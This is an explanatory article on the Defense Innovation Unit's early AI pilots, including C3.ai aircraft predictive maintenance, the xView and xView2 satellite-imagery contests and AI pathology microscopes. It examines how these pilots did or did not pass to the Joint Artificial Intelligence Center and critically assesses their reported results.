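# The Defense Innovation Unit's Early AI Pilots and Their Hand-off to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

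## What were DIU and the JAIC, and how was work meant to pass between them?

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is an office of the United States Department of Defense that finds commercial technology and tests it on military problems. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the department's central office for artificial intelligence (AI). It operated from June 2018 until early 2022, when, according to the DoD Inspector General (2024), it merged with three other offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). From 2017, DIU ran a series of small AI trials, called pilots or prototypes, in fields such as aircraft maintenance and disaster imagery. The JAIC was to take over the ones that worked and spread them across the armed forces. Officials described this plan most fully at a Senate hearing on 12 March 2019, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's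 *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021).

### DIU and its contracts

Secretary of Defense Ash Carter announced the unit in a lecture at Stanford University in April 2015. It opened in Mountain View, California, four months later as the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), and added offices in Boston and Austin in 2016. According to the timeline in the Defense Innovation Unit's *2020 Annual Report*, DIUx moved in February 2018 into the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which also houses the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and in August the Pentagon's leaders dropped "Experimental" from the name to signal that the unit was permanent.

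Michael Brown, a former head of the software company Symantec, became DIU's director that autumn. In his written testimony for the March hearing, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives within the Defense Innovation Unit*, Brown (2019) noted that American defence research had made up more than a third of the world's research and development in 1960 but only 3.7 per cent in 2016. The military therefore had to buy from companies that had never depended on it. Brown thought "misaligned economics" usually kept such companies away, more than ethics or culture did. A start-up could run out of money before the Pentagon awarded it a contract under the standard rules.

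DIU's remedy was the Commercial Solutions Opening, a competitive solicitation that it devised with an Army contracting office in New Jersey and first used in June 2016. A military organisation first brings DIU a problem. DIU staff check that companies already sell something relevant, then post a description of the problem, often no longer than a paragraph, without a detailed list of requirements. Companies answer with five pages of text or fifteen slides. DIU invites a short list to pitch in person, chooses one or more, and negotiates an Other Transaction agreement, a type of contract exempt from most standard federal purchasing rules. The company then runs its pilot with the military partner. If the pilot succeeds, the partner can sign a production contract without a new competition. A solicitation may draw more than a hundred companies, and one or two normally reach this last step.

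A production agreement can be worth far more than the prototype that led to it. Zimperium received $181,500 for a prototype of its mobile-device security product. In September 2020 it won a production agreement with the Defense Information Systems Agency worth up to $16.7 million, to protect as many as 205,000 devices. The agreement's figures are maximums, and the agency may have bought less.

In its first years DIU could not sign these agreements itself and relied on the Army's New Jersey office, which had other primary duties. Brown told senators in a written answer that the office could not keep up with demand. The Pentagon gave DIU its own authority in November 2018, and DIU signed its first agreement under it in July 2019, four months after the hearing.

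The process was also slower than DIU wanted. In 2020, DIU took an average of 149 days to award a prototype contract after a solicitation closed, up from 127 in 2019. Its goal was 60 to 90 days. DIU attributed the delay mainly to a growing number of projects and proposals. The average prototype then ran for 13 months, bringing the total to about a year and a half. By December 2020, DIU had started 95 projects and finished 36, and 26 products had passed to a military customer: two in 2017, four in 2018, nine in 2019 and eleven in 2020.

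DIU also reported that 43 per cent of its projects had led to at least one such transition. This rate seems to leave out pilots that were still running, because 43 per cent of all 95 projects would be about 41, too many to have shared 26 products. Counting only finished projects gives about 15, which is consistent with that total.

### What "transition" and "fielded" mean

These counts depend on DIU's own definitions. A product has transitioned when a defence organisation "signs a follow-on agreement or contract" for it or formally takes over its management. It is fielded when a defence organisation uses it in operations.

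A product can meet either definition without meeting the other. A service may sign a production contract months before anyone uses the software, and some tools go into use without a follow-on contract. For example, DIU listed its disaster-imagery algorithms as fielded in 2020 but gave no transition date for them. Neither term measures how well a product works or how many units use it. A transition also doesn't have to involve the JAIC. If the Air Force signs a contract for a maintenance tool, DIU counts a transition even if no other service uses the tool.

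### The founding of the JAIC

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, called for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC on 27 June 2018. In a note for government contractors, the law firm Covington (2018) summarised the centre's goals as delivering AI faster, widening its effect across the department, and better coordinating existing AI work.

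Shanahan's memo put the JAIC under the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, while DIU answered to Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering. The memo left Griffin in charge of developing new AI technologies but, as Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) noted, gave him no clearly specified role in the new centre. Any hand-off from DIU to the JAIC would have to pass from Griffin's chain of command to Deasy's.

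Brendan McCord worked on both sides of the hand-off. He was DIUx's head of machine learning, where, according to CNAS's *Brendan McCord*, a think-tank biography, he led several AI prototypes and supported Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse surveillance video with AI. On 12 July 2018, two weeks after Shanahan's order, he spoke about the JAIC to the Defense Innovation Board at DIUx's headquarters. Ferdinando (2018), in *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*, a Pentagon news report, still gave him his DIUx title. Soon afterwards, Defense Daily's *Lead Official Details Mission Of Pentagon’s New AI Center* called him the JAIC's "chief architect". A Brookings biography names him as its founder.

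McCord helped to design the centre and to write the AI strategy that it was to carry out, but "founder" is too strong a word for him. The board had proposed such an office in 2016, Shanahan ordered it, and Deasy was responsible for it. In a 2019 interview on the podcast Eye on AI, after he had left the Pentagon, McCord described his role more modestly, saying that his job at DIU "led to strategy development and to the formation of a new team". His background may explain why the strategy resembles DIU's practice. As he described it, a small team takes one specific problem, works directly with the users, delivers early and only then expands.

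### What the JAIC could and could not do

The JAIC's first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, no relation to the deputy secretary, who had spent the previous two years running Project Maven. When he testified in March 2019, he had been in the post for just over two months and had 30 staff, on loan from the services and other parts of the Pentagon. He expected to have more than 50 within five months. The centre would not get permanent posts until fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon had requested $268 million to fund it in that fiscal year.

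The JAIC's main projects were to be National Mission Initiatives, each on a problem that several services shared. The JAIC would lead these with teams of its own staff and specialists on rotation from elsewhere. It would also help individual services and agencies run their own projects, called Component Mission Initiatives.

The founding memo had named Project Maven the first National Mission Initiative. General Shanahan, however, told the Senate that the "first two" were predictive maintenance, which uses data to forecast when a part will fail, and humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. The maintenance work would start with the H-60 helicopter, and the disaster work would start with wildfires and hurricanes. But his written testimony placed Maven's work under an initiative called Perception, so he was most likely counting only the projects the JAIC had started itself.

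Each initiative was also meant to help build a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable software tools, standards and cloud services that later projects could use, according to the public summary of the Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy. McCord said on the podcast that this was needed because the Pentagon had more than 600 active AI projects, each with its own way of handling data, development and purchasing. General Shanahan gave a figure of 511 for fiscal year 2018 and added that the number depended on who had written it.

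The memo also told the services and agencies to coordinate with the chief information officer on every AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year, a threshold that the Pentagon would review annually. This requirement was much weaker than the oversight of almost all military AI that Breaking Defense reported. In *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, Deasy (2018) told a House subcommittee in December that the JAIC would not control the projects' execution or funding. It would start to ensure that they used common tools, managed their data well and tested rigorously, and it might take on a greater role "over time, when properly resourced".

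When Senator Martin Heinrich asked in March 2019 whether the coordination was happening, General Shanahan replied that it was "not fully in place yet". The Pentagon had no separate budget line for AI, and for fiscal year 2020 the JAIC was relying on budget officials to ask the services what they were spending. Shanahan sought to attract the services with money, data and tools. He expected to spend about $30 million on six to ten Component Mission Initiatives that year.

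The $15 million rule hardly mattered for DIU's pilots. DIU's 208 prototype agreements up to the end of 2020 totaled $644.5 million, an average of about $3 million each, well under the threshold. The JAIC's lack of control over service budgets mattered more. The JAIC could recommend a successful pilot to the Army or the Navy and help pay for it, but it could not make either adopt it.

### The division of labour in March 2019

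Brown, General Shanahan and Peter Highnam, the deputy director of DARPA, appeared together before the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities on 12 March 2019. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, asked how they coordinated their work. They described a division based largely on time, which General Shanahan summarized as "AI now to AI next, and Mr. Brown in between". DARPA funded long-term research, such as work on AI systems that can explain their decisions. DIU took products that companies already sold and aimed to have a prototype in the field within 24 months, or 12 to 18 for software. The JAIC would provide the infrastructure to make successful products available to all the services. Highnam was glad to have a partner for the engineering, deployment and upkeep that follow research.

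Brown put the hand-off in one sentence: "If successful, we transition those to JAIC so they can be scaled".

The boundary was less clear in the strategy, which gave the JAIC the job of "identifying and delivering prototypes" as well as scaling them. The JAIC could therefore run its own pilots, and DIU could still pass a product straight to a service. Both were already happening in maintenance. The JAIC had begun with the H-60, while DIU was working on other aircraft. Deasy expected the JAIC to turn to those only once the H-60 project was well under way.

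Both offices still had good reason to want the arrangement. DIU needed buyers because its own budget supplied only $66 million of the $644.5 million in prototype funding up to 2020. Most of the rest came from the services and other military organisations, and a partner that had paid for a trial still had to find the money for production. Senator Gary Peters cited the slow and often late federal budget as one of the things that put companies off. Brown answered that DIU was still looking at "How do we ensure that there's a transition" after a prototype succeeds, and had to use a variety of techniques, including a Pentagon fund for rapid innovation. He said the JAIC made the problem much easier in AI because it had the infrastructure and the people to offer a product to every service. At the end of 2018, DIU had achieved only six transitions across all fields of technology.

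General Shanahan told the subcommittee, "We need early demonstrable wins". He gave himself about a year to deliver working tools and two years to begin judging whether the department was changing. He said AI was "science fiction" to people until they could try it for themselves. The JAIC had 30 staff and no purpose-designed contracts of its own, and in its first year it mostly used existing ones. DIU could offer products that had already been through a military trial. It also knew the companies, having awarded contracts to 103 of them by then, including 43 that were new to defence work.

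It is less clear how firm the agreement was. In his spoken testimony, Brown said that the two offices "already have in place a strategic partnership". His written statement also described the partnership as existing, but in an earlier passage he wrote only that he had agreed "the outlines" with General Shanahan and anticipated a close partnership, with DIU at the leading edge of the National Mission Initiatives and its prototypes preparing the ground for the JAIC to scale. Neither man described a budget for the hand-off or a test for deciding when a pilot was ready. The most concrete step was a production agreement that DIU and the JAIC were still trying to arrange on the day of the hearing. A company from one of DIU's pilots would hold the agreement with the JAIC, so that any service could buy through it.

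## Did the aircraft and vehicle maintenance pilots work, and who took them over?

Brown was almost certainly referring to C3.ai, a Californian software firm called C3 IoT when it began working for DIU. He didn't name the company, but his written statement singled out its aircraft-maintenance software as something that DIU and the JAIC would scale together. The software did spread to more aircraft, but through a contract that DIU arranged, with the Army and the Air Force as customers, while the JAIC worked on separate maintenance tools for helicopters.

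### The C3 pilot

The pilot began with the E-3 Sentry, an Air Force radar plane from the 1970s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's AI Transformation Takes Off* (2019), a member of AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, had seen deployed mechanics tracking maintenance in spreadsheets. Within six months AFWERX had found money and support from Air Force leaders, and it took on the project with DIU. C3 reached a prototype agreement in late 2017, 90 days after first meeting defence officials, according to C4ISRNET's *A new artificial intelligence contract to keep planes flying*.

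DIU soon added other aircraft. In *Machines don't have to break* (Robinson, 2018), Colonel David Robinson, then DIU's acting military director, listed active agreements for the C-5 Galaxy transport and the F-16 fighter by August 2018, with one for the F-35 fighter to follow. The prototype period ended in December 2019.

The E-3 was a hard place to start because it has no telemetry, the automatic stream of sensor readings that a modern aircraft such as the F-35 produces. The project relied on ten years of supply data and five years of maintenance reports, and the material included handwritten pilots' logs. Lieutenant Colonel Dave Harden of AFWERX called it "the toughest AI project because it was all unstructured data and text". Before C3 could predict anything, its software had to work out from these notes which part had failed, when, and on which aircraft.

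A model learns from such a history what tends to come before a failure. For example, if a certain pump often fails a few weeks after mechanics first note a small leak, a new note about a leak raises the estimated risk for that aircraft. Sensor data can give an earlier sign, such as a slowly rising temperature that nobody has recorded. When the risk for a part passes a set threshold, the software alerts the maintenance staff, who can inspect the part or replace it at a convenient time.

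DIU first tested the E-3 predictions against past failures, part by part. In this kind of test, analysts give the model records up to a certain date, then compare its forecasts with what broke afterwards. Brown told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this method measured how accurate the predictions were, how much they mattered, and where they would most reduce costs or increase aircraft availability. The test was cheap and put no aircraft at risk, but it couldn't show what mechanics would do with a forecast, because the failures had already happened.

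### Predicted failures and prevented failures

Brown reported that early results indicated "a potential 28 percent decrease in unscheduled maintenance" across six subsystems of the E-3, and a reduction of more than 32 per cent across ten subsystems of the C-5. In a press summary of DIU's annual report for 2018, Reichmann instead wrote that DIU's analysts had found they could predict 28 per cent of the E-3's unscheduled maintenance and 32 per cent of the C-5's. Defense Department officials likewise told C4ISRNET in January 2020 that C3 had been able to predict about a third of unscheduled events.

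An example with invented numbers shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose that six subsystems across a fleet would fail unexpectedly 100 times in a year, and that a model predicts 28 of these failures. Six of the warnings come too late for anyone to act, and in four more cases the base has no spare part. Mechanics prevent the other 18 failures, so unscheduled maintenance falls by 18 per cent even though the model predicted 28 per cent of the failures.

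False alarms add work that neither percentage measures. If the model also flags 30 parts that would have lasted, mechanics must do 30 needless inspections and may throw away some good parts. The fleet would then have 82 unexpected repairs, 18 planned ones and 30 needless checks, or 130 jobs where it used to have 100. A model that flagged every part every day would "predict" all 100 failures but be useless. Brown's account of the tests gave no false-alarm rate, so it is impossible to tell how much extra work would have come with the 28 per cent.

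The figures also covered only part of each aircraft. If the six subsystems in the example accounted for 40 per cent of all unscheduled repairs, cutting their failures by 18 per cent would reduce unscheduled repairs overall by about 7 per cent.

DIU had tested the E-3 model on past records, so "predicted" is the safer reading. Brown's "potential" decrease was an upper limit that assumed mechanics would receive every correct warning in time and have the parts to act on it.

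The projected savings call for the same caution. DIU's 2018 report estimated that using the C3 prototype across all military aircraft could save $3 billion to $5 billion a year in maintenance spending. *Mission Ready*, a 2020 JAIC article on its logistics work, put the Pentagon's total maintenance spending at $78 billion a year. The forecast saving on aircraft alone equals about 4 to 6 per cent of that total, which also covers ships, vehicles and everything else.

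Preventing a failure doesn't save the whole cost of a repair. In the example, the Air Force still has to buy and replace the 18 parts. It avoids cancelled flights, rushed deliveries and any damage a failing part would have done to other parts. Much of that benefit is extra flying time, which doesn't reduce the maintenance budget.

The Air Force could also save money directly by leaving usable parts in place longer, but only with evidence from the model that this was safe. Harden said the E-3 study had found 48 parts that the Air Force was very probably replacing too often, and DIU's 2018 report also concluded that maintenance crews often removed parts with working life left in them. Robinson put the potential savings on the E-3 at $186 million, without giving a period. For its larger estimate, DIU also assumed that results from a few types of aircraft would hold for all the others, despite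 their different parts and records. That estimate was a rough forecast of possible savings, and the trials had not measured savings on that scale.

### The Bradley pilot

DIU's Army pilot covered the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armoured troop carrier, starting with major systems such as the engine, transmission and brakes. According to Robinson, DIU, the Army's Bradley office and the Army's New Jersey contracting office took about 90 days to go from the solicitation to the start of prototype work. The DIU team included Army and Air Force reservists and National Guard members.

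The work had four phases. The team first had to move the data to a place where algorithms could use it, which Robinson called an "enormous task". It would then assess the data, build a trial product, and evaluate that product to decide what data to collect next. Robinson cited an estimate that the Army was using as little as 1 per cent of its available maintenance and supply data to anticipate repairs.

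The role of Uptake Technologies, which sells predictive software to industry, is harder to establish. Robinson did not name the Bradley contractor. He cited Uptake's case study of a North American railway, in which AI had created about $160,000 of value a year for each of more than 600 locomotives, or about $100 million in all. He expected similar potential in the Bradley. But the case study was the company's own, and a railway can collect data from its locomotives far more regularly than an army can from vehicles on exercise or at war. The case study was a reason to run the pilot, but it is not evidence of how the pilot turned out.

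Brown told senators in March 2019 that DIU and the JAIC would begin their work on ground vehicles with the Bradley. DIU was still working on the Bradley that September, according to Nextgov's *DIU brings predictive maintenance to the Navy* (2019). In its 2020 annual report, DIU did not mention the Bradley and instead described a ground-vehicle prototype with the Marine Corps and an unnamed AI company. It also reported that the Army had adopted C3's software, but for aircraft. None of these accounts indicates that the Bradley pilot led to a production contract or that the JAIC took it over.

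### The production contract

DIU's deputy director, Mike Madsen, told Inside Defense that DIU awarded C3 its production agreement in November 2019 through the contracting office of Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support agency. When C3 announced the deal on 15 January 2020, C4ISRNET reported it as a five-year contract between DIU and C3, worth up to $95 million. It was the first production contract from DIU's AI group. Neither C4ISRNET nor the company's announcement, *US Defense Department Awards C3.ai $95M Contract Vehicle to Improve Aircraft Readiness*, mentioned the JAIC.

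The contract did what Brown had wanted from an agreement with the JAIC, because any of the services and other federal agencies could buy through it. It also eased the shortage of production money after a trial. Two months before the award, Madsen had told Nextgov that if DIU had to wait for the next budget, "that technology is already last generation". With the contract in place, a service could order the software whenever it had the funds.

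The $95 million was a ceiling, and each customer placed its own task orders, or individual purchases, under it. The Army was the first to order, buying predictive maintenance for 200 Apache and 200 Black Hawk helicopters, according to Inside Defense, although the prototypes had used Air Force planes. In January 2020 C3's president, Ed Abbo, was still discussing with officials how to move the Air Force aircraft onto the new contract. The company's announcement counted the E-3, C-5, F-16 and F-35 among its "successful US Air Force implementations", but at that point these were completed trials, and the Air Force had not yet ordered the software under the production contract.

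DIU kept the job of finding more users, which Brown had expected the JAIC to take on. In its 2019 annual report, DIU said it was working to scale the software across the military, according to FedScoop's *DIU's innovation efforts continue to expand, annual report shows*. A year later, DIU wrote that the product had passed in 2019 to "Air Force and Army customers". It named the JAIC as a partner in other projects in the same report, so it probably left the JAIC out here deliberately.

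The JAIC may still have helped. In written testimony in March 2019, General Shanahan mentioned work on the availability of Air Force equipment "in partnership with Defense Innovation Unit". But as far as is known, the services were the buyers, and DIU and Washington Headquarters Services managed the contract. It is unclear why the JAIC did not hold the contract, though its inexperience with its own contracts may be enough to explain it.

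### The JAIC's helicopter tools

The JAIC started its own maintenance project in January 2019 with the H-60, the family of helicopters that includes the Black Hawk. General Shanahan gave the Senate three reasons for the choice: there was enough data to train algorithms, the project would have defined criteria for its return on investment, and the Secretary of Defense wanted more aircraft ready to fly.

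Its clearest product was the Engine Health Model, which JAIC described in July 2020. The model estimates the probability that an engine will suffer a "hot start", in which it overheats as it starts up and then needs maintenance. Carnegie Mellon University helped develop the model and had by then handed it to the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, the Army unit that flies special forces. The regiment used the estimates to plan maintenance and to keep doubtful engines off critical or remote missions. A forecast could help even when no spare part was available, because a commander could choose another helicopter. JAIC's account did not include an accuracy figure or a count of failures avoided.

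A second tool, AutoFire, dealt with engines that had already failed. The Army may send a failed H-60 engine to a depot in Corpus Christi, Texas, where mechanics take it apart and report on each component. A board of experts met every quarter to work out the causes. AutoFire was meant to analyse the reports automatically and identify the main cause sooner. An Army news article, *AMCOM G-3 partners with JAIC* (Parrish, 2021), reported that the JAIC had funded the tool for the Army's aviation and missile command. An official there described its benefits as still to come.

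Neither tool seems to have come from DIU's pilots. The JAIC credited the Engine Health Model to its work with Carnegie Mellon, and AutoFire to the Air Force Research Laboratory and another Pentagon office devoted to "algorithmic warfare". Neither the JAIC's article nor Parrish's mentioned DIU or C3.

The two offices were working on the same helicopter. The Army had ordered C3's software for 200 Black Hawks by January 2020, and later that year DIU helped the Air Force add the HH-60 Pave Hawk, the Black Hawk's rescue version. Yet in mid-2020 the JAIC asked industry for information about a tool to predict the health of aircraft components. It may have wanted something C3 didn't offer, but one of its stated goals was to find AI products the services already had and reduce duplication, and C3's software was an obvious candidate.

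### The state of the maintenance data

Both offices ran into poor records. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked General Shanahan what stood in the way of using predictive maintenance widely, he answered that critical data were "often missing, incorrect, or at too low resolution", and that the services recorded related systems inconsistently. The Navy had told the JAIC that limited communications at sea explained some of the gaps. For the time being, AI specialists and maintenance experts were correcting the H-60 data after the fact.

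Such errors harm both the training and the testing of a model. If a mechanic records a failed valve as a failed pump, the model learns the wrong pattern. Analysts testing the model on past records may then count a correct forecast as a miss, or a wrong one as a success, so a good test score is weak evidence that the model is accurate unless someone has checked the records.

Abbo was less worried. He told Inside Defense that the Pentagon's data were "no better or worse" than those in oil and gas, power or banking. Abbo was selling the software, but he and General Shanahan may also have been talking about different things. C3 needed usable records for one type of aircraft at a time, whereas Shanahan wanted common standards so that a tool built for one service would work for another. He also wanted future equipment purchases to give the government ownership of the data needed for AI analysis.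 A pilot could proceed without these changes, which only the Pentagon could make.

### Adoption since 2020

In September 2020 the Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office, which brings new technology into maintenance, signed a deal for C3's software, giving the software a long-term owner outside DIU. FedScoop's *Air Force expands its predictive maintenance AI* reported that the deal covered the whole Air Force and included training in data science so that the service could apply the software to new aircraft itself.

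DIU's report for that year gave the first results from aircraft in service. Since adopting the software, the Air Force had seen 40 per cent less unscheduled maintenance on "high-priority aircraft subsystems", and the Army had seen 24 per cent fewer severe malfunctions in flight. DIU repeated the figures in its catalogue entry, *C3.ai, Inc. — Predictive Maintenance*. The figures are stronger evidence than the earlier tests because they describe fewer failures, not just correct forecasts. But DIU did not give the number of aircraft, the period or the basis for comparison. The Army had been using the software under the new contract for only about a year. Severe malfunctions are presumably uncommon, so a few incidents could have changed the percentage a lot.

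Audits in 2022 found much less change across the military as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the services "do not replace parts or components regularly based on predictive maintenance forecasts". Although the Pentagon first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had made limited progress until recently. GAO also found that they had no firm plans for where to expand predictive maintenance or how to measure its results. According to Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more* (2022), the obstacles GAO identified were weak oversight, a lack of concrete objectives and little enthusiasm among mechanics. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded the same year that the department had not fully implemented predictive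 maintenance on any weapon system, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*.

DIU's 40 per cent figure and GAO's findings can both be right. An Air Force unit may have acted on forecasts for a few important subsystems while most mechanics continued to replace parts on a schedule or after they broke. But GAO's findings count against the estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion in savings, which assumed use on every military aircraft. The services could not have saved that much without regularly replacing parts based on forecasts, or shown the savings without a way to measure results.

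The Air Force has kept buying its version of the C3 software, called PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant). Airforce Technology, a trade publication, reported that the service had used up a contract ceiling of $100 million on PANDA and raised it to $450 million, with the term running to October 2029. This contract may be DIU's 2019 agreement in modified form or a separate one that the Rapid Sustainment Office signed later. Both are production agreements of the same type, but DIU's had an original ceiling of $95 million. The new ceiling is a poor guide to future spending. In June 2025 C3 AI, as the company now calls itself, announced the first order under the raised ceiling, for $13 million, to extend the system to more aircraft and add algorithms that use sensor data.

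Elsewhere in the Air Force, adoption still depends on the type of equipment. John Sneden, who oversees engines at the service's Life Cycle Management Center, told reporters in July 2026 that predictive tools were typically used on engines of "a commercial style", where the Air Force could benefit from what civilian operators had already done (McDonald, 2026, *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts*).

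## What became of the disaster-imagery, health and other pilots?

For disaster imagery, DIU ran public contests with prize money, whereas it had hired C3.ai for a maintenance pilot. It opened the first contest, xView, in March 2018, three months before the JAIC existed.

### The xView contest

DIU ran the xView contest with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military and the intelligence services. Entrants had to write software to find and name objects in satellite photographs. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest's dataset, which contained about a million objects in 60 classes, from small cars to oil tankers, across more than 1,400 square kilometres. Workers had drawn a box around each object by hand. Each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so the smallest objects were about ten pixels across. McCord, later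 the JAIC's "chief architect", co-wrote the paper.

Entrants had to beat a baseline, an existing object detector that the organisers had trained in three ways. The organisers scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the scores for all 60 object classes. The score for each class rises as the software finds more of the real objects and falls as it draws boxes around things that aren't there. The three versions scored 0.15, 0.15 and 0.26. They did best on large objects against plain backgrounds, such as airliners on runways, and almost never found pickup trucks, huts or tents.

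Brown told the Senate that the contest drew more than 4,000 submissions from 100 participants, and that the best algorithms were "300 percent more accurate" than the government's baseline. The University of Adelaide's *2nd place in xVIEW Challenge* (2018), an announcement by the runner-up, repeated the figure. Neither gave the winning score. An increase of 300 percent means four times as much, and four times the strongest baseline's 0.26 would exceed the maximum score of 1. Either the comparison was with a weaker baseline, or the figure loosely meant "three times". Even four times a weaker baseline's 0.15 would be only 0.6. The gain was also in how well software drew boxes around everyday objects, which is weak evidence of how well it would assess a disaster.

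Brown said emergency personnel used the winning algorithm to identify flooded areas and impassable roads after Hurricane Florence in September 2018. The contest had tested the detection of objects such as buildings, trucks and ships, so the algorithm presumably needed further training to recognise flooding. Brown did not name the agency that used it or say how accurate it was.

### xView2 and building damage

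The second contest, in 2019, was designed for disasters from the start. The JAIC sponsored it with DIU, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the National Security Innovation Network, another Pentagon office. Entrants received satellite images of the same place before and after a disaster. Their software had to find each building in the first image and grade its damage in the second. Entries were due by 22 November, according to FedScoop's *DIU challenge takes on algorithms to assess building damage*.

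Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) explained in *xBD* that grading damage mattered because California's fire department and Air National Guard had told them that analysts often had time only to mark buildings as "damaged" or "undamaged". The new dataset, xBD, used four levels: no damage, minor damage such as missing parts of a roof, major damage such as a partly collapsed wall, and destroyed. It covered 19 disasters, including hurricanes, wildfires, earthquakes and tsunamis. Annotators outlined each building in the earlier image, laid the outlines over the later one and graded the damage. Experts from the Air National Guard, NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then checked a random sample and found that 2 to 3 per cent of the labels were wrong.

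xBD's reported size is 850,736 building annotations. The paper's counts for each damage level, including unclassified buildings, add up to exactly half of that. The larger total evidently includes each building twice, once in each image, so the dataset covers about 425,000 buildings.

About three-quarters of the buildings were undamaged, so software that always answered "no damage" would be right about 75 per cent of the time but useless to a rescue team. To avoid rewarding this, the organisers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the cases the software reports that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds). A low value for either pulls the score down. Finding the buildings counted for 30 per cent of the final mark and grading the damage for 70 per cent, so an entry with 0.84 for finding and 0.79 for grading would get 0.805 overall.

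The organisers' baseline scored only 0.27 for grading damage. It correctly identified fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage and classified most of the rest as having minor damage.

DIU later reported more than 2,000 submissions and several winners with "an 80% damage assessment success rate". The 80% figure most likely came from the contest's combined score. *3rd place solution for xView2 Damage Assessment Challenge* (Khvedchenya, 2020) reports a score of 0.805 on the held-out test images. If the 80% is a combined score, the share of buildings graded correctly could be higher or lower, depending on how many undamaged buildings an area contains.

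Later research found that the winning methods partly judged each building by the state of its neighbours. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a test set, xFBD, made by blending single damaged buildings from the tsunami images into undamaged neighbourhoods. The best xView2 software did noticeably worse on these pictures as a result. For floods, the labels encourage this way of judging. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that xBD counts a building as damaged if water surrounds it. Such software can still map the worst-hit districts well, but is less reliable for deciding which house on a street needs help.

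### Use in fires, and the JAIC's part

The Defense Innovation Unit reported that the top xView2 entries were used during the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, the California wildfires of 2020 and several coastal hurricanes. The Australian fires were a demanding first use because they were already burning when the contest closed. The unit published an example from California's Valley Fire in which the software marked the damaged structures. It did not report how accurate the software was in these disasters or how much time it saved.

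DIU lists FEMA, NASA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and three Californian agencies as end users, and the JAIC only as a sponsor. Gupta and colleagues also thanked a JAIC officer, Colonel Christopher Dinote, for help with the dataset and the contest. The Department of Defense (2019) said prize winners were eligible for follow-on work with the Pentagon, but DIU reported no such contract with the JAIC or anyone else. DIU spent $400,000 on prizes and released the winning code publicly. The JAIC could have used that code without a formal hand-off, but there is no evidence of whether it did.

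General Shanahan said in his March 2019 testimony that the JAIC's disaster-relief initiative would also reuse tools and lessons from Project Maven. Maven and xView2 could have complemented each other, because Maven worked on video, which can follow a fire as it moves, while xView2 compared still images taken before and after a disaster.

By May 2020 the disaster-relief initiative no longer appeared under its own name. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of briefing slides, listed seven areas of work, including health, logistics and "Threat Reduction & Protection" but not disaster relief. The JAIC may have moved disaster relief into one of the seven.

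### Predictive Health

In August 2019, General Shanahan announced what he called a "predictive health project" with DIU and the services' surgeons general (Daigle, 2019, *DoD AI chief cites progress on agency's artificial-intelligence capabilities*). The project, then only a plan, was to cover health records, medical images, and the prevention of suicide and post-traumatic stress.

Captain Hassan Tetteh, a Navy surgeon who led the JAIC's health work, gave a presentation with Craig Mermel of Google, *AI Fuels Smarter Medical Imaging and Better Outcomes*. They said the JAIC funded a solicitation in early 2020 for ways to bring AI into radiology and pathology, the study of tissue samples. MilitarySpot (2020) reported that by late August the project involved three companies and the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals. In September, Defense One's *Microscopes Powered by Google’s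 AI Could Change Cancer Diagnostics* reported that DIU had awarded Google Cloud a contract. A Google executive put its value at seven figures.

Google was to put cancer-detecting software into microscopes. The optics company Jenoptik later joined DIU's effort to sell the microscopes. Enlitic, which makes AI software for medical scans, received a separate DIU contract for a two-year pilot at military and veterans' hospitals, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Enlitic was to connect its software to the hospitals' record and image systems, and the hospitals would then study its effect on diagnosis.

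The JAIC paid for this work from the beginning and its staff helped develop the software, so neither office had a finished pilot to hand to the other. The two offices chose the companies together, and DIU awarded the contracts. Brown and General Shanahan had described a different arrangement to the Senate, in which DIU would prove a product and then pass it to the JAIC. The JAIC counted the microscope among its own health products in May 2020, months before Google had a contract. Tetteh told Federal News Network, in *JAIC, DIU join forces to fight cancer with technology*, that DIU was working "side by side" with the JAIC on testing and on plans for other cancers.

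By then the JAIC had the staff and budget for this role. It had 75 government staff in spring 2020, up from 30 a year earlier, and a budget of $243 million. But its health work was still at an early stage. The May slides listed seven funded health products and two that were ready as prototypes, and gave no number for products in regular use.

### How the microscope works

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of tissue on glass slides. To teach a computer to do the same, a laboratory first scans the slides, and experts mark the areas that contain tumour. The Navy's medical centre in San Diego had scanned and labelled thousands of samples, which JAIC staff used to train and refine models, according to Nextgov's *Defense Department Jumpstarts Deployment of AI-Driven, Cancer-Detecting Augmented Reality Microscopes*.

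During training, the model estimates the probability of tumour in each small patch of a scanned slide. A program compares the estimate with the experts' label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can give useful estimates for slides it has never processed.

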